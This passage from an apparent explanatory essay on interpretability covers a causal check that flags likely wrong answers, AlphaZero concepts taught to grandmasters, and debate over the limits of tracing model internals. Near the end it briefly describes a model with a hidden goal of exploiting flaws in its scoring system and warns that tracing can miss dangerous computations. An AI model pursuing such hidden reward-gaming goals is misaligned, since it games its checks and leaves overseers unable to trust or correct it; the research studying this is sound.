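The causal check did best on eight of ten such tests, and on average its AUROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. On price questions in the familiar format, the probe predicted better than the causal check, at 0.955 against 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. The probe had presumably relied on information that was present in the model and correlated with right answers in the familiar format, but that the model did not use to produce them.

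Huang and colleagues got weaker results where they knew less about the mechanism, as with exam questions that came from many subjects and had little in common beyond being multiple choice. On the familiar versions of these questions, the causal check scored 0.785, slightly lower than the model's confidence, which scored 0.810.

This is prediction in a limited sense, because the model has to process the question first. With the check, a user can tell that an answer is probably wrong before anyone has marked it, but not what the model will write.

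### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had also considered. They looked for a direction v, using as few of the network's numbers as possible, such that

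v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and the worse continuation. Such a direction may stand for something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

The first filter kept only directions for teachable concepts, meaning those that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from example positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter kept only directions that could be described better using AlphaZero's games than using human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also tested whether directions found in this general way affect play. Steering AlphaZero along directions for known strategic themes could help it solve puzzles about those themes.

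The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all with world championship titles. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
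| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25 percent before the lessons to 47 percent after. A spectator who used these rates as the probability of AlphaZero's move would get 2.0 bits of surprise from the move at the first rate and 1.1 bits at the second.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterwards.

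The study had only four players, so it is a proof of concept. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, then missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues accept that the players may simply have learned to expect odd moves. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this. The researchers used such a comparison when they taught the concepts to other networks, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

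The researchers never gave the grandmasters a name or definition for any concept, and they say their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. If the players did learn the concepts, they became better at predicting AlphaZero, though no one could say exactly what they had learned.

### The argument over limits

Reading a model's internals should make it less surprising, because surprise depends on what the observer knows. The grandmasters' scores support this, as does the network that learned to add on a circle, whose sudden improvement would not have surprised anyone tracking the right frequencies. The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared ways of locating a mechanism. The methods that reproduced the mechanism's effects more accurately were usually also better at predicting whether the model's answers were right, though this gain stopped once the reproduction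 was almost perfect.

One objection is that a full account of a model may be about as long as the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues found that, even for simple prompts, a faithful description seemed to need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Nobody could hold such a description in mind, and anyone who used a computer to follow it step by step might as well run the model.

A partial understanding of a model's internals can still be enough to predict something useful. For example, the features active at a line break in a poem can reveal the coming rhyme. The evidence that these internals are enormously complex is a reason to doubt that we can predict every word of an answer, but not that we can predict its last word or whether it is right.

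Understanding a system and being able to predict it often go together, but neither guarantees the other. The centre column of Rule 30 suggests that a system can be hard to predict even when we have a short and complete account of it. The line relating medical advice to home repairs gives fairly good forecasts, although nobody knows why it holds.

A partial account of a model's internals may also leave out the part that matters. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model finds the opposite of "small", their method could not detect one important step, which worked by changing where the model's attention went. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation in the same way, and that finding nothing should therefore reassure a developer only slightly.

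If tracing finds no dangerous mechanism, the chance that a model contains one may fall only slightly. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 10 percent and thinks tracing would reveal the mechanism a quarter of the time if it were there. Finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7 percent. OpenAI's failure to find the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's weaker safety research also supports this objection.

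Most of the successful predictions also began with someone choosing what to predict. A persona vector needs a named trait, and the causal check needs a task that researchers have already analysed. Tracing depends less on choosing a target in advance, and it sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They expected the features for those flaws to be active only when the flaws were relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the model. However, they had chosen this model because they already knew about its goal.
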